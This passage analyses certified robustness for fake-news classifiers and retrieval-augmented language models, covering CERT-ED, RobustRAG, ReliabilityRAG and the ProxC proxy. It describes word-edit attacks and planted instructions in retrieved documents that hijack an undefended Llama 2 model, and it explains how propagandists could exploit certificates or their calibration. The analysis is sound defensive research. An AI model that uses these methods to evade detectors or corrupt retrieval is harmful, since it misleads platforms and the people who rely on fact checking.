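Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i words to replace, and each chosen word has V − 1 possible replacements. The exact count takes much more computation when insertions and deletions are also allowed, so for CERT-ED Huang and colleagues use a lower limit on the count, which they estimate is about a tenth of the exact count.

For a 270-word text, a vocabulary of 50,265 and a radius of 6, the formula gives about 8 × 10³⁹ texts, a 40-digit number. Each of them keeps at least 264 of the original words. The number of possible 270-word texts has 1,270 digits, so the certificate covers a tiny share of them.

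CERT-ED's median certified cardinality has 38 digits on LUN at a rate of 0.9, and 55 digits on SatNews at 0.95. For the same certified accuracy on SatNews, CERT-ED's sets were up to 10¹⁰ times as large as RanMASK's. That factor corresponds to fewer than two extra edits, because each extra edit multiplies the size of the set by over two million for an article of that length.

On LUN, most of AdaptDel+'s advantage over CERT-ED comes from deleting more words, which a developer can also do with a fixed rate. Huang and colleagues compare AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at a rate of 0.9, and the median cardinality rises from about 10³⁸ to 10⁶⁷. But CERT-ED had already reached about 10⁶¹ in the earlier paper at a rate of 0.95, with accuracy one point higher than AdaptDel+. By the same conversion, the remaining difference is less than one edit. Plain AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 0.95 balances accuracy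 and cardinality slightly better, with 96.19 per cent accuracy and a median cardinality of about 10⁶⁶.

### How the radius compares with real attacks

Whether a radius of six words is enough depends on how many words an attacker needs to change. Attacks on other fake-news classifiers give a rough idea. BERT-ATTACK changed 1.1 per cent of words, which would be three words in an average LUN article and within the radius. TextFooler changed 11.7 per cent, which would be 32 words and far outside it.

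The comparison is rough because the articles and classifiers differ, and it may make the certificate look more useful than it is. A smoothed classifier is harder to fool, so an attack that needs three changes against an ordinary classifier may make more changes against a smoothed one.

None of these radii covers a full rewrite. TREPAT's faithful paraphrase of an eleven-word sentence about food prices took six word edits, which equals the median radius for a whole LUN article at a deletion rate of 0.9. If a language model rewrote every sentence that heavily, an average LUN article would end up about 150 edits from the original, but the radius cannot exceed 68 even at a deletion rate of 0.99.

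An attack outside the radius can still fail. Huang and colleagues tested this on five datasets with five attack programs, each used in two ways, which made 50 settings. In the direct tests, the program attacked the defended classifier. In the transfer tests, it attacked an undefended classifier, and the researchers then tried the successful examples on the defended one. They report that CERT-ED did better than RanMASK in 38 settings, although the accuracies they list give 37. On LUN and SatNews, CERT-ED did better in all 20 settings.

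The next table gives accuracy in the direct tests, in per cent, with both defences at a rate of 0.9.

| Attack | LUN, undefended | LUN, RanMASK | LUN, CERT-ED | SatNews, undefended | SatNews, RanMASK | SatNews, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 95.5 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| CLARE | 91.5 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| BAE, insertions | 80.1 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
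| BERT-ATTACK | 57.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 51.3 | 74.5 | 83.3 |
| TextFooler | 64.6 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 50.7 | 80.7 | 83.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 78.5 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 61.4 | 80.8 | 81.8 |

CERT-ED helped a great deal against every attack that had seriously damaged the undefended model. On SatNews, every CLARE attack on the two defended models ran out of time after ten minutes and counted as a failure, so those figures are not evidence of robustness. To save time, the classifier voted over only 100 copies per query in these tests, compared with 1,000 for ordinary predictions. None of the five attack programs rewrites whole sentences, so the results do not show how well CERT-ED would work against TREPAT or an imitation of CNN.

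A model without a certificate can do about as well as one with a certificate. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues attacked 200 LUN articles and compared the certified model CERT-ED with FreeLB, an uncertified model that had gone through adversarial training. Under insertions by BAE, FreeLB classified 99.0 per cent correctly and CERT-ED 95.5 per cent. Under BERT-ATTACK, FreeLB classified 87.0 per cent correctly and CERT-ED 96.0 per cent. With only 200 articles, the first gap is small enough to need checking on a larger sample.

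### Edits that change the truth

A larger radius is an improvement only if the edits inside it leave the correct label unchanged. Inserting "not" into a claim can change that label, and so can replacing "eight" with "six" in "Sleipnir has eight legs".

Let c(x) be the smallest number of word edits that changes the correct label of a text x. Suppose a classifier labels x correctly and has a certified radius of at least c(x). Some text within that radius has a different correct label, but the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives it the same label as x, so the classifier must get that text wrong. A classifier that is always right can therefore have a radius of at most c(x) − 1, which is zero for the claim about Sleipnir.

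The problem affects most fact checking. Many false claims in FEVER are an edit or two away from a true one, so even a radius of two words is too large for them.

A propagandist could even exploit the guarantee. If the classifier accepts an accurate article as credible with a radius of 6, the propagandist can change a death toll, the name of the guilty party and up to four other words, and the classifier is guaranteed to still accept it. An ordinary classifier might also miss these changes, but the certificate makes it certain in advance that this one will.

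Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, such as classifying film reviews, where the verdict may depend on one adjective. But they argue that fake-news detection usually relies on features spread across the whole text. The results partly support this. At a deletion rate of 0.95, the median radius was 3 for film reviews in the IMDB dataset and 10 for LUN articles, although the reviews, which average 231 words, are not much shorter than the articles.

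The strength of the reply depends on what the label describes. If it describes the publisher, as in BODEGA's hyperpartisan news task, no rewording can change it, and every certificate protects a correct answer. Labels for the style of a whole article are nearly as safe, because six edits seldom remove a slant that runs through 300 words. BODEGA's manual analysis supports this, as the attack substantially changed the meaning of only one news article in 20, compared with five claims. Propaganda labels for single sentences are less safe, because a 23-word sentence may contain only one loaded phrase, and a couple of edits can remove it and change the correct label.

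Platforms that use publisher labels usually want to stop false stories, so they use the label as a proxy for truth. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's prediction of that label will not change after a few edits, even if an edit makes the story false. This is useful for recognising an unreliable outlet's article after such edits, but it does not help detect a false detail in an article that otherwise looks reliable.

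A limit on edits also leaves out changes that a certificate ought to cover, such as a faithful rewrite of a whole article. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that keep the meaning.

### Does the classifier recognise outlets?

An accuracy of 99.16 per cent is suspiciously high for judging whether news is reliable. Professional fact-checkers need time and outside sources to do that, but the classifier had only the text. It may have scored so well because it had learned to recognise the outlets.

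The experiment with a deletion rate of 0.99 gives some support to this. Each copy of an average LUN article kept fewer than three words, and about one copy in 15 kept none, yet the vote gave the right label to 86.89 per cent of the articles. A thousand such copies together contain nearly all the article's words but preserve very little of their order or of the argument. The classifier must have relied mostly on which words an article uses, and can hardly have compared the article's claims with each other. Those words could reflect the article's topic, a house style or a phrase that one publisher repeats. The 86.89 per cent would also be less impressive if one label were much more common than the other.

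The results of Wu and colleagues also suggest that classifiers rely on outlet style. Their ordinary RoBERTa classifier reached an F-score of 82.1 per cent on LUN articles from publishers outside the training data, while Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.16 per cent with the same type of model. F-scores and accuracy are different measures, and the two groups may have prepared the data differently, so the 17-point gap does not prove that outlet style is the cause. Splitting the dataset so that no publisher appears in both the training and test articles, and then certifying the classifier again, would settle much of the question.

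If the classifier does rely on outlet style, that reliance would explain both its large radius and its weakness against rewriting. House style shows in hundreds of words, so the vote stays nearly unanimous when six of them change. A rewrite in another outlet's style changes all the evidence at once, which may be why Wu and colleagues' imitations of CNN and the National Enquirer did so much damage on LUN. The classifiers that are easiest to fool by restyling could therefore have large certified radii.

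### Guarantees about who shares a story

Some detectors also use the network of accounts that share a story, and a certificate for them can limit the number of accounts or links the attacker changes. The simplified detector that averages the suspicion ratings of all sharing accounts shows how such a proof works. Ten accounts rated 0.8 have shared a false article, and the threshold is 0.5. If an attacker adds m accounts, the worst case is that each has a rating of 0, which gives

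score ≥ (10 × 0.8) / (10 + m).

The certified radius is five accounts, because the score is still at least 0.53 with five added accounts but can fall to exactly 0.5 with six, and the detector then accepts the article. Adding accounts does not change the article, so this certificate, unlike a word certificate, cannot cover a change that alters the correct label.

Real detectors use graph neural networks, for which the proofs are much harder. Voting over altered copies can be adapted to these networks. Huang and colleagues cite work by Schuchardt and colleagues that provides edit-distance certificates for graph classifiers, where an edit might add or remove a link instead of a word.

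Another kind of proof covers tampering with a detector's training data. In their July 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues cite one such study for graph-based detectors, by Gosch and colleagues (2025), and describe it in a single sentence. It concerns provable robustness to poisoned training data and to backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a trained model fail when they appear. To defend against false interactions, one method they list treats each link between a user and a story as possibly unreliable, but they warn that such defences usually fail against long campaigns. So such proofs exist for graphs in general, but certified results for a detector of false stories on a real social network are still missing.

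### Guarantees when some retrieved documents are false

For systems that search for evidence, a proof can assume that the attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented RobustRAG, the first defence of this type. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents that a search has found.

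An ordinary system gives the model all the documents together, so one planted instruction can affect how the model processes the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and combines the answers. For questions with fixed options, it takes a majority vote. For free-text answers, it either keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, or adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word across the separate documents.

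Suppose that a system checks a claim by taking a vote among ten documents, and that seven lead to "refuted", two to "supported" and one to no answer. An attacker who replaces k′ documents can take at most k′ votes from the leader and give k′ to the runner-up, so the verdict is safe if the lead is more than 2k′. Here the lead is five, so two false documents can at most narrow the vote to five to four, but three could reverse the verdict.

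The certificate holds whatever the attacker writes in the corrupted documents, including hidden instructions and fluent forgeries. It doesn't depend on edit distance, so it covers a complete rewrite as fully as a changed comma. The table shows Xiang and colleagues' results for two seven-billion-parameter models when the attacker controls one of ten documents. The ranges cover both models and the different ways of combining answers.

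| Type of question | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Certified accuracy is much higher for multiple choice, where a simple vote is enough. A fact-checker's verdict is also a choice from a short list, so certified accuracy might be similarly high there. But Xiang and colleagues tested question answering and short biographies, not fact checking, and used only 100 questions per dataset.

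The defence also worked against actual attacks. On RealtimeQA, planted instructions made an undefended Llama 2 model give the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions, compared with at most 12 per cent under RobustRAG. Certified accuracy falls as the attacker corrupts more documents, and reaches zero when five of the ten documents are corrupted.

Attacks on fact-checkers can exceed these limits. In the tests by He and colleagues, planted evidence made up a quarter of what the InFact system retrieved and 65 per cent of what DEFAME retrieved. If a quarter of the evidence is planted, or two or three documents in ten, a vote gives the right answer only if the genuine documents largely agree. At 65 per cent, the attacker has a majority and no vote can help. Reading documents separately also makes it harder to check a claim that needs facts from two of them, such as where the director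 of *Bullitt* was born. RobustRAG can group neighbouring documents, but one false document can then corrupt the answer from its whole group.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to keep more of the information by removing suspicious documents and letting the model read the rest together. Their method also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model then marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other, and the program looks for the largest group of documents without a contradiction. If several groups are equally large, it chooses the one whose documents rank higher in the search results, on the assumption that high positions are harder for an attacker to reach.

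If the second model never made a mistake, this would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues also prove a result that allows for mistakes. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of keeping a malicious one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that

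ε₁ < μ / m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em).

Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below one half and δ is a small positive constant.

These conditions are demanding. With eight honest documents and two malicious ones, ε₁ must be below about 6 per cent and, even with the most favourable constants, ε₂ must be below about 14 per cent if μ is close to one half. The model that Shen and colleagues use to find contradictions is wrong on about 9 per cent of ordinary test pairs and 30 per cent of deliberately difficult ones. In those tests the model chooses among three relations, so its error rates aren't directly comparable with these limits, but they give little reason to assume that the conditions hold. The limit on ε₁ also becomes stricter as documents are added, falling to about 0.6 per cent with 80 honest documents, although the theorem applies only when the number of documents is large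 enough. Such a low rate would be hard to achieve for breaking news, because honest reports of it often contradict each other.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes another provably robust way to combine retrieved documents. *RAGSentinel* (2026) compares a separate model's internal representations of the documents and removes the documents whose representations lie far from the rest. Its guarantee requires an honest majority, and the defence assumes the attacker cannot access the separate model.

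An honest majority is a reasonable assumption when one attacker plants a few pages among many independent ones, but less so when a false story has already spread, because dozens of sites may repeat it without any attacker's help. A search for the satirical story about Sean Connery's letter to Apple could return mostly pages that present it as true. Xiang and colleagues point out that when useful documents do not outnumber malicious ones, even a person could not find the right answer from the documents alone. Soon after a false story appears, there may be only one or two useful documents.

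## What does a guarantee cost, and can a cheaper one be trusted?

An ordinary classifier runs once for each text. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier 5,000 times for each text to test CERT-ED, which takes a vote over copies with randomly deleted words. The first 1,000 copies decide the label. The program then uses another 4,000 to estimate the vote share, from which it calculates the radius. It needs fresh copies for this because a lucky first batch would otherwise inflate the estimate. If the two batches favour different labels, the program keeps the label from the first and reports a radius of zero.

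### The cost of a million verdicts

A platform that receives a million posts a day would need five billion runs a day at 5,000 runs per post. Each run is quick because, at a deletion rate of 0.9, a copy keeps only about a tenth of the words. Huang and colleagues timed the whole procedure on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and did the same in the AdaptDel paper. The last column converts their times into the number of processors needed for a million texts a day.

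| Method | Dataset | Seconds per text | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED | AG-News | 2.4 | 28 |
| CERT-ED | LUN | 4.8 | 56 |
| CERT-ED | SatNews | 5.8 | 67 |
| RanMASK | LUN | 14.6 | 170 |
| AdaptDel | LUN | 3.2 | 37 |
| AdaptDel+ | LUN | 2.2 | 26 |

A large platform could afford a few dozen processors. But these times are for a RoBERTa model, and Gemma 7B has more than 50 times as many parameters. If running time grew in proportion to model size, certifying a million articles like those in LUN with CERT-ED would take roughly 3,000 processors.

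Four fifths of the runs only measure the protection. The vote makes the classifier more robust whether or not anyone calculates a radius, so a platform could stop after the first 1,000 copies, but it would not know which of its verdicts the guarantee covers.

Sampling can also stop early if the platform only needs to know whether the guarantee holds at one radius. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) starts with a small sample and draws a larger one only if the answer is still unclear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) improves the stopping rule. In one test on small images, the new rule needed an average of 531 samples per decision, compared with 1,976 for the older one. The reduction was smaller at larger radii, and neither paper's figures are for text.

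### What the 95 per cent refers to

Huang and colleagues set the confidence level at 95 per cent. At a million texts a day, up to 50,000 certificates could therefore be based on a failed estimate of the vote shares.

Each of those 50,000 cases allows a successful attack only if the estimate is wrong by enough to overstate the radius, some text within that radius changes the label, and an attacker finds that text.

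For most texts, the chance of a false certificate is also far below 5 per cent. With two labels and a deletion rate of 0.9, a radius of 6 requires a vote share above 96.9 per cent. If the true share were only 96.9 per cent, the odds against all 4,000 copies getting the same label would be more than 10⁵⁰ to one. The chance of a false certificate comes near 5 per cent only for texts whose true share is just below what the radius requires.

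An attacker with such a borderline text could exploit this by resubmitting it, because the program draws new copies each time. Ten submissions could give up to a 40 per cent chance of at least one false certificate. With 4,000 unanimous copies, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent reduces the lower limit on the vote share only from 99.93 to 99.83 per cent, which still supports a radius of 6. The maximum expected number of failures in a million texts falls from 50,000 to 1,000.

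### What a moderator can do with a certificate

A moderator sees only the text that arrives, which may already contain an attacker's edits. The useful question is whether the unseen original would have received the same label. The certificate therefore has to cover every original from which the attacker could have made the received text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call this set the inverse ball. If B(x) is the set of texts that an attacker can make from x, the inverse ball of a received text x′ is

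B⁻¹(x′) = {x : x′ is in B(x)}.

When the attacker may insert, delete and substitute in any combination, every edit can be undone by one edit. The texts within a given number of edits of a received text are therefore the same as the originals it could have come from in that many edits. If the classifier accepts a text with a certified radius of 6, the attacker cannot have produced it by making six or fewer edits to a text the classifier would have rejected. The label may still be wrong, since the classifier could have misjudged the original too.

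When an attacker can only insert or only delete words, the limit on changes depends on whether the vote shares are measured on the original text or the received text. If someone adds "Allegedly" to "Corrupt officials betrayed voters", the moderator has to delete a word to get back to the original. For vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, CERT-ED's limits are six inserted words or 21 removed ones when the shares are measured on the original, and 21 inserted words or six removed ones when they are measured on the received text.

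When the radius is too small, the system can abstain and leave the decision to a person or a slower check. On AG-News, the full certificate left out 10.7 per cent of the texts at a radius of one word and 85.4 per cent at a radius of five. With a million texts a day, even the lower rate would leave 107,000 to check, which would take about 1,800 hours at one minute each. Most of these texts would not have been tampered with, because a missing certificate is not a sign of tampering.

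An attacker can also try to make the system abstain, which sends the post to the queue without breaking the guarantee. If the platform leaves queued posts visible, a false story can spread while it waits. If the platform hides them, an attacker could delay accurate reports by filling the queue with borderline posts.

### Replacing the certificate with a threshold

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose ProxC, a cheaper test that stands in for the full certificate. It makes one randomly altered copy of the received text, runs the classifier on it and approves the label if its score exceeds a threshold λ. A high score does not prove that the label is stable, so the method limits how often approval is a mistake:

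average probability that the attack has changed the label and the proxy approves it ≤ α.

This is a marginal guarantee, meaning that the limit applies to the average over future texts and not to any single text. The tests on AG-News use a limit of 5 per cent.

To choose λ, the program runs the full certificate once on each of a few hundred unlabelled texts. A text that passes cannot lead to a false approval, so only the others count. If there are n texts and the proxy approves k of those without a full certificate, λ must be high enough that

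(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α′.

α′ is a stricter limit than α to allow for the attacker's edits. In the text experiments it is α × p^r, where p is the deletion rate and r is the number of edits. With 500 texts, a deletion rate of 0.9 and one edit, α′ is 4.5 per cent, so k can be at most 21, and about 54 texts would lack a full certificate. With five edits, k can be at most 13 and about 427 texts would lack a full certificate, so the threshold has to be much higher.

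The next table shows the published results on AG-News. Except in the last column, the figures are percentages of all texts. The full certificate covers any r edits, while Zargarbashi and colleagues present the proxy's guarantee as covering r insertions.

| Edits (r) | Full certificate | Approved by the proxy | Approved without a full certificate | Share of approvals without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
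| 1 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 4.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9 | 45.2 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 73% |

At one edit, the proxy approves most of the texts that the full method certifies. At five edits, it approves only 4.5 per cent of texts, compared with 14.6 per cent for the full method, and nearly three quarters of the texts it approves are not certified by the full method. The average error stays within the limit mainly because the proxy approves so few texts. Some of the uncertified texts may still be robust, but a moderator who looked only at approved texts would be wrong to assume an error rate below 5 per cent.

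The proxy also covers fewer kinds of edit. Zargarbashi and colleagues could calibrate it effectively only for insertions, so it gives no guarantee against substitutions such as replacing "Despite" with "Given".

Even the guarantee for insertions appears to protect against deletions instead. The published calibration assumes that r edits can multiply the proxy's chance of approving a text by at most 1/p^r. That limit holds when an attacker removes words, but not when an attacker inserts them. Suppose the proxy approves only copies containing the word "confirmed", which the original text lacks. The chance of approval is 0, so the assumed limit after r edits is also 0. But if the attacker inserts the word, it survives in one copy in ten at a deletion rate of 0.9, and the chance of approval rises to 0.1.

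A corrected version would need to account for inserted words that remain in the copy. Among AG-News texts without a full certificate, this could raise the false approval rate by about 1 percentage point for one insertion and 35 points for five. A 5 per cent limit on false approvals would allow only one or two insertions.

### Certifying and labelling are separate costs

ProxC approves or rejects a label with one run, but the label itself still comes from a vote over many copies. On images, Zargarbashi and colleagues used 50 copies for the label and 1,950 for the full certificate. ProxC replaced those 1,950 runs with one, which cut the total from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. If a platform kept CERT-ED's 1,000 copies for the label, the total would fall from 5,000 runs to 1,001, a factor of five.

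A variant called ProxC-A uses a single copy for both the label and the approval, so its guarantee applies to that one random prediction instead of the more stable result of a vote.

A platform can also use the proxy as a first filter and run the full certificate only on texts that the proxy rejects. On images, this reduced total computation by a factor of 1.3 to 3.8, with the smallest saving at the largest radius. With CERT-ED's sample sizes and the approval rates on AG-News, it would take an average of about 2,170 runs per text for one edit and 4,820 for five, compared with 5,000 for the full method. Texts that the proxy wrongly approves would still get through, because the full certificate is not run on them.

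### When the attacker chooses the originals

The marginal guarantee assumes that the calibration texts resemble the future originals, before any attacker edits them. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control which originals arrive. The guarantee accounts for the worst permitted edit to each original, but it holds only on average over originals that nobody selected for their weakness.

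In moderation, the attacker often writes the original post too, and so can choose its topic. Suppose the proxy makes no false approvals on 90 per cent of posts but can be fooled on half of the remaining 10 per cent, which are about a new disease. The false-approval rate still averages the promised 5 per cent, but a propagandist who posts only about the disease can succeed half the time.

The risk varied between classes even when no attacker chose the inputs. In a test on ten kinds of image, about 6 per cent of the proxy's approvals lacked a full certificate, but the share was 12 per cent for cats and deer. The errors were concentrated among images that scored just above the threshold. Separate thresholds for each class would help, but they need more calibration data and would not protect a topic that the platform had not defined as its own class.

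News also changes without any attacker. Han and colleagues' rumour detector was much less accurate on some events than on others, and a proxy calibrated before an event could be similarly unreliable during it. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent unlabelled texts. Certifying 500 articles for this would take about 40 minutes on one processor at CERT-ED's speed on LUN, so a platform could recalibrate several times a day.

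They did not test this remedy, and it has several limits in moderation:

- Recent posts may already contain an attacker's edits, while the proof requires clean originals.
- A campaign can begin and end between two calibrations.
- An opponent with many accounts could post harmless texts that the full method certifies easily. These would lower the apparent rate of false approvals and loosen the threshold.
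- The new threshold again controls only an average, so an attacker can look for the next weak topic.

A small calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. Across 500 random sets of 100 images, the false-approval rate at one radius averaged 2.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With sets of 5,000, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Larger sets give more consistent rates, but they take longer to collect, and the news can change in the meantime.

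Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method only where some errors are tolerable, as in auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. A platform could use it to monitor its classifier's robustness on ordinary traffic, if the calibration matches the kind of edit it wants to cover. But if an opponent may have chosen a post because the proxy fails on it, the platform needs a guarantee for that particular text, which still requires the full certificate.
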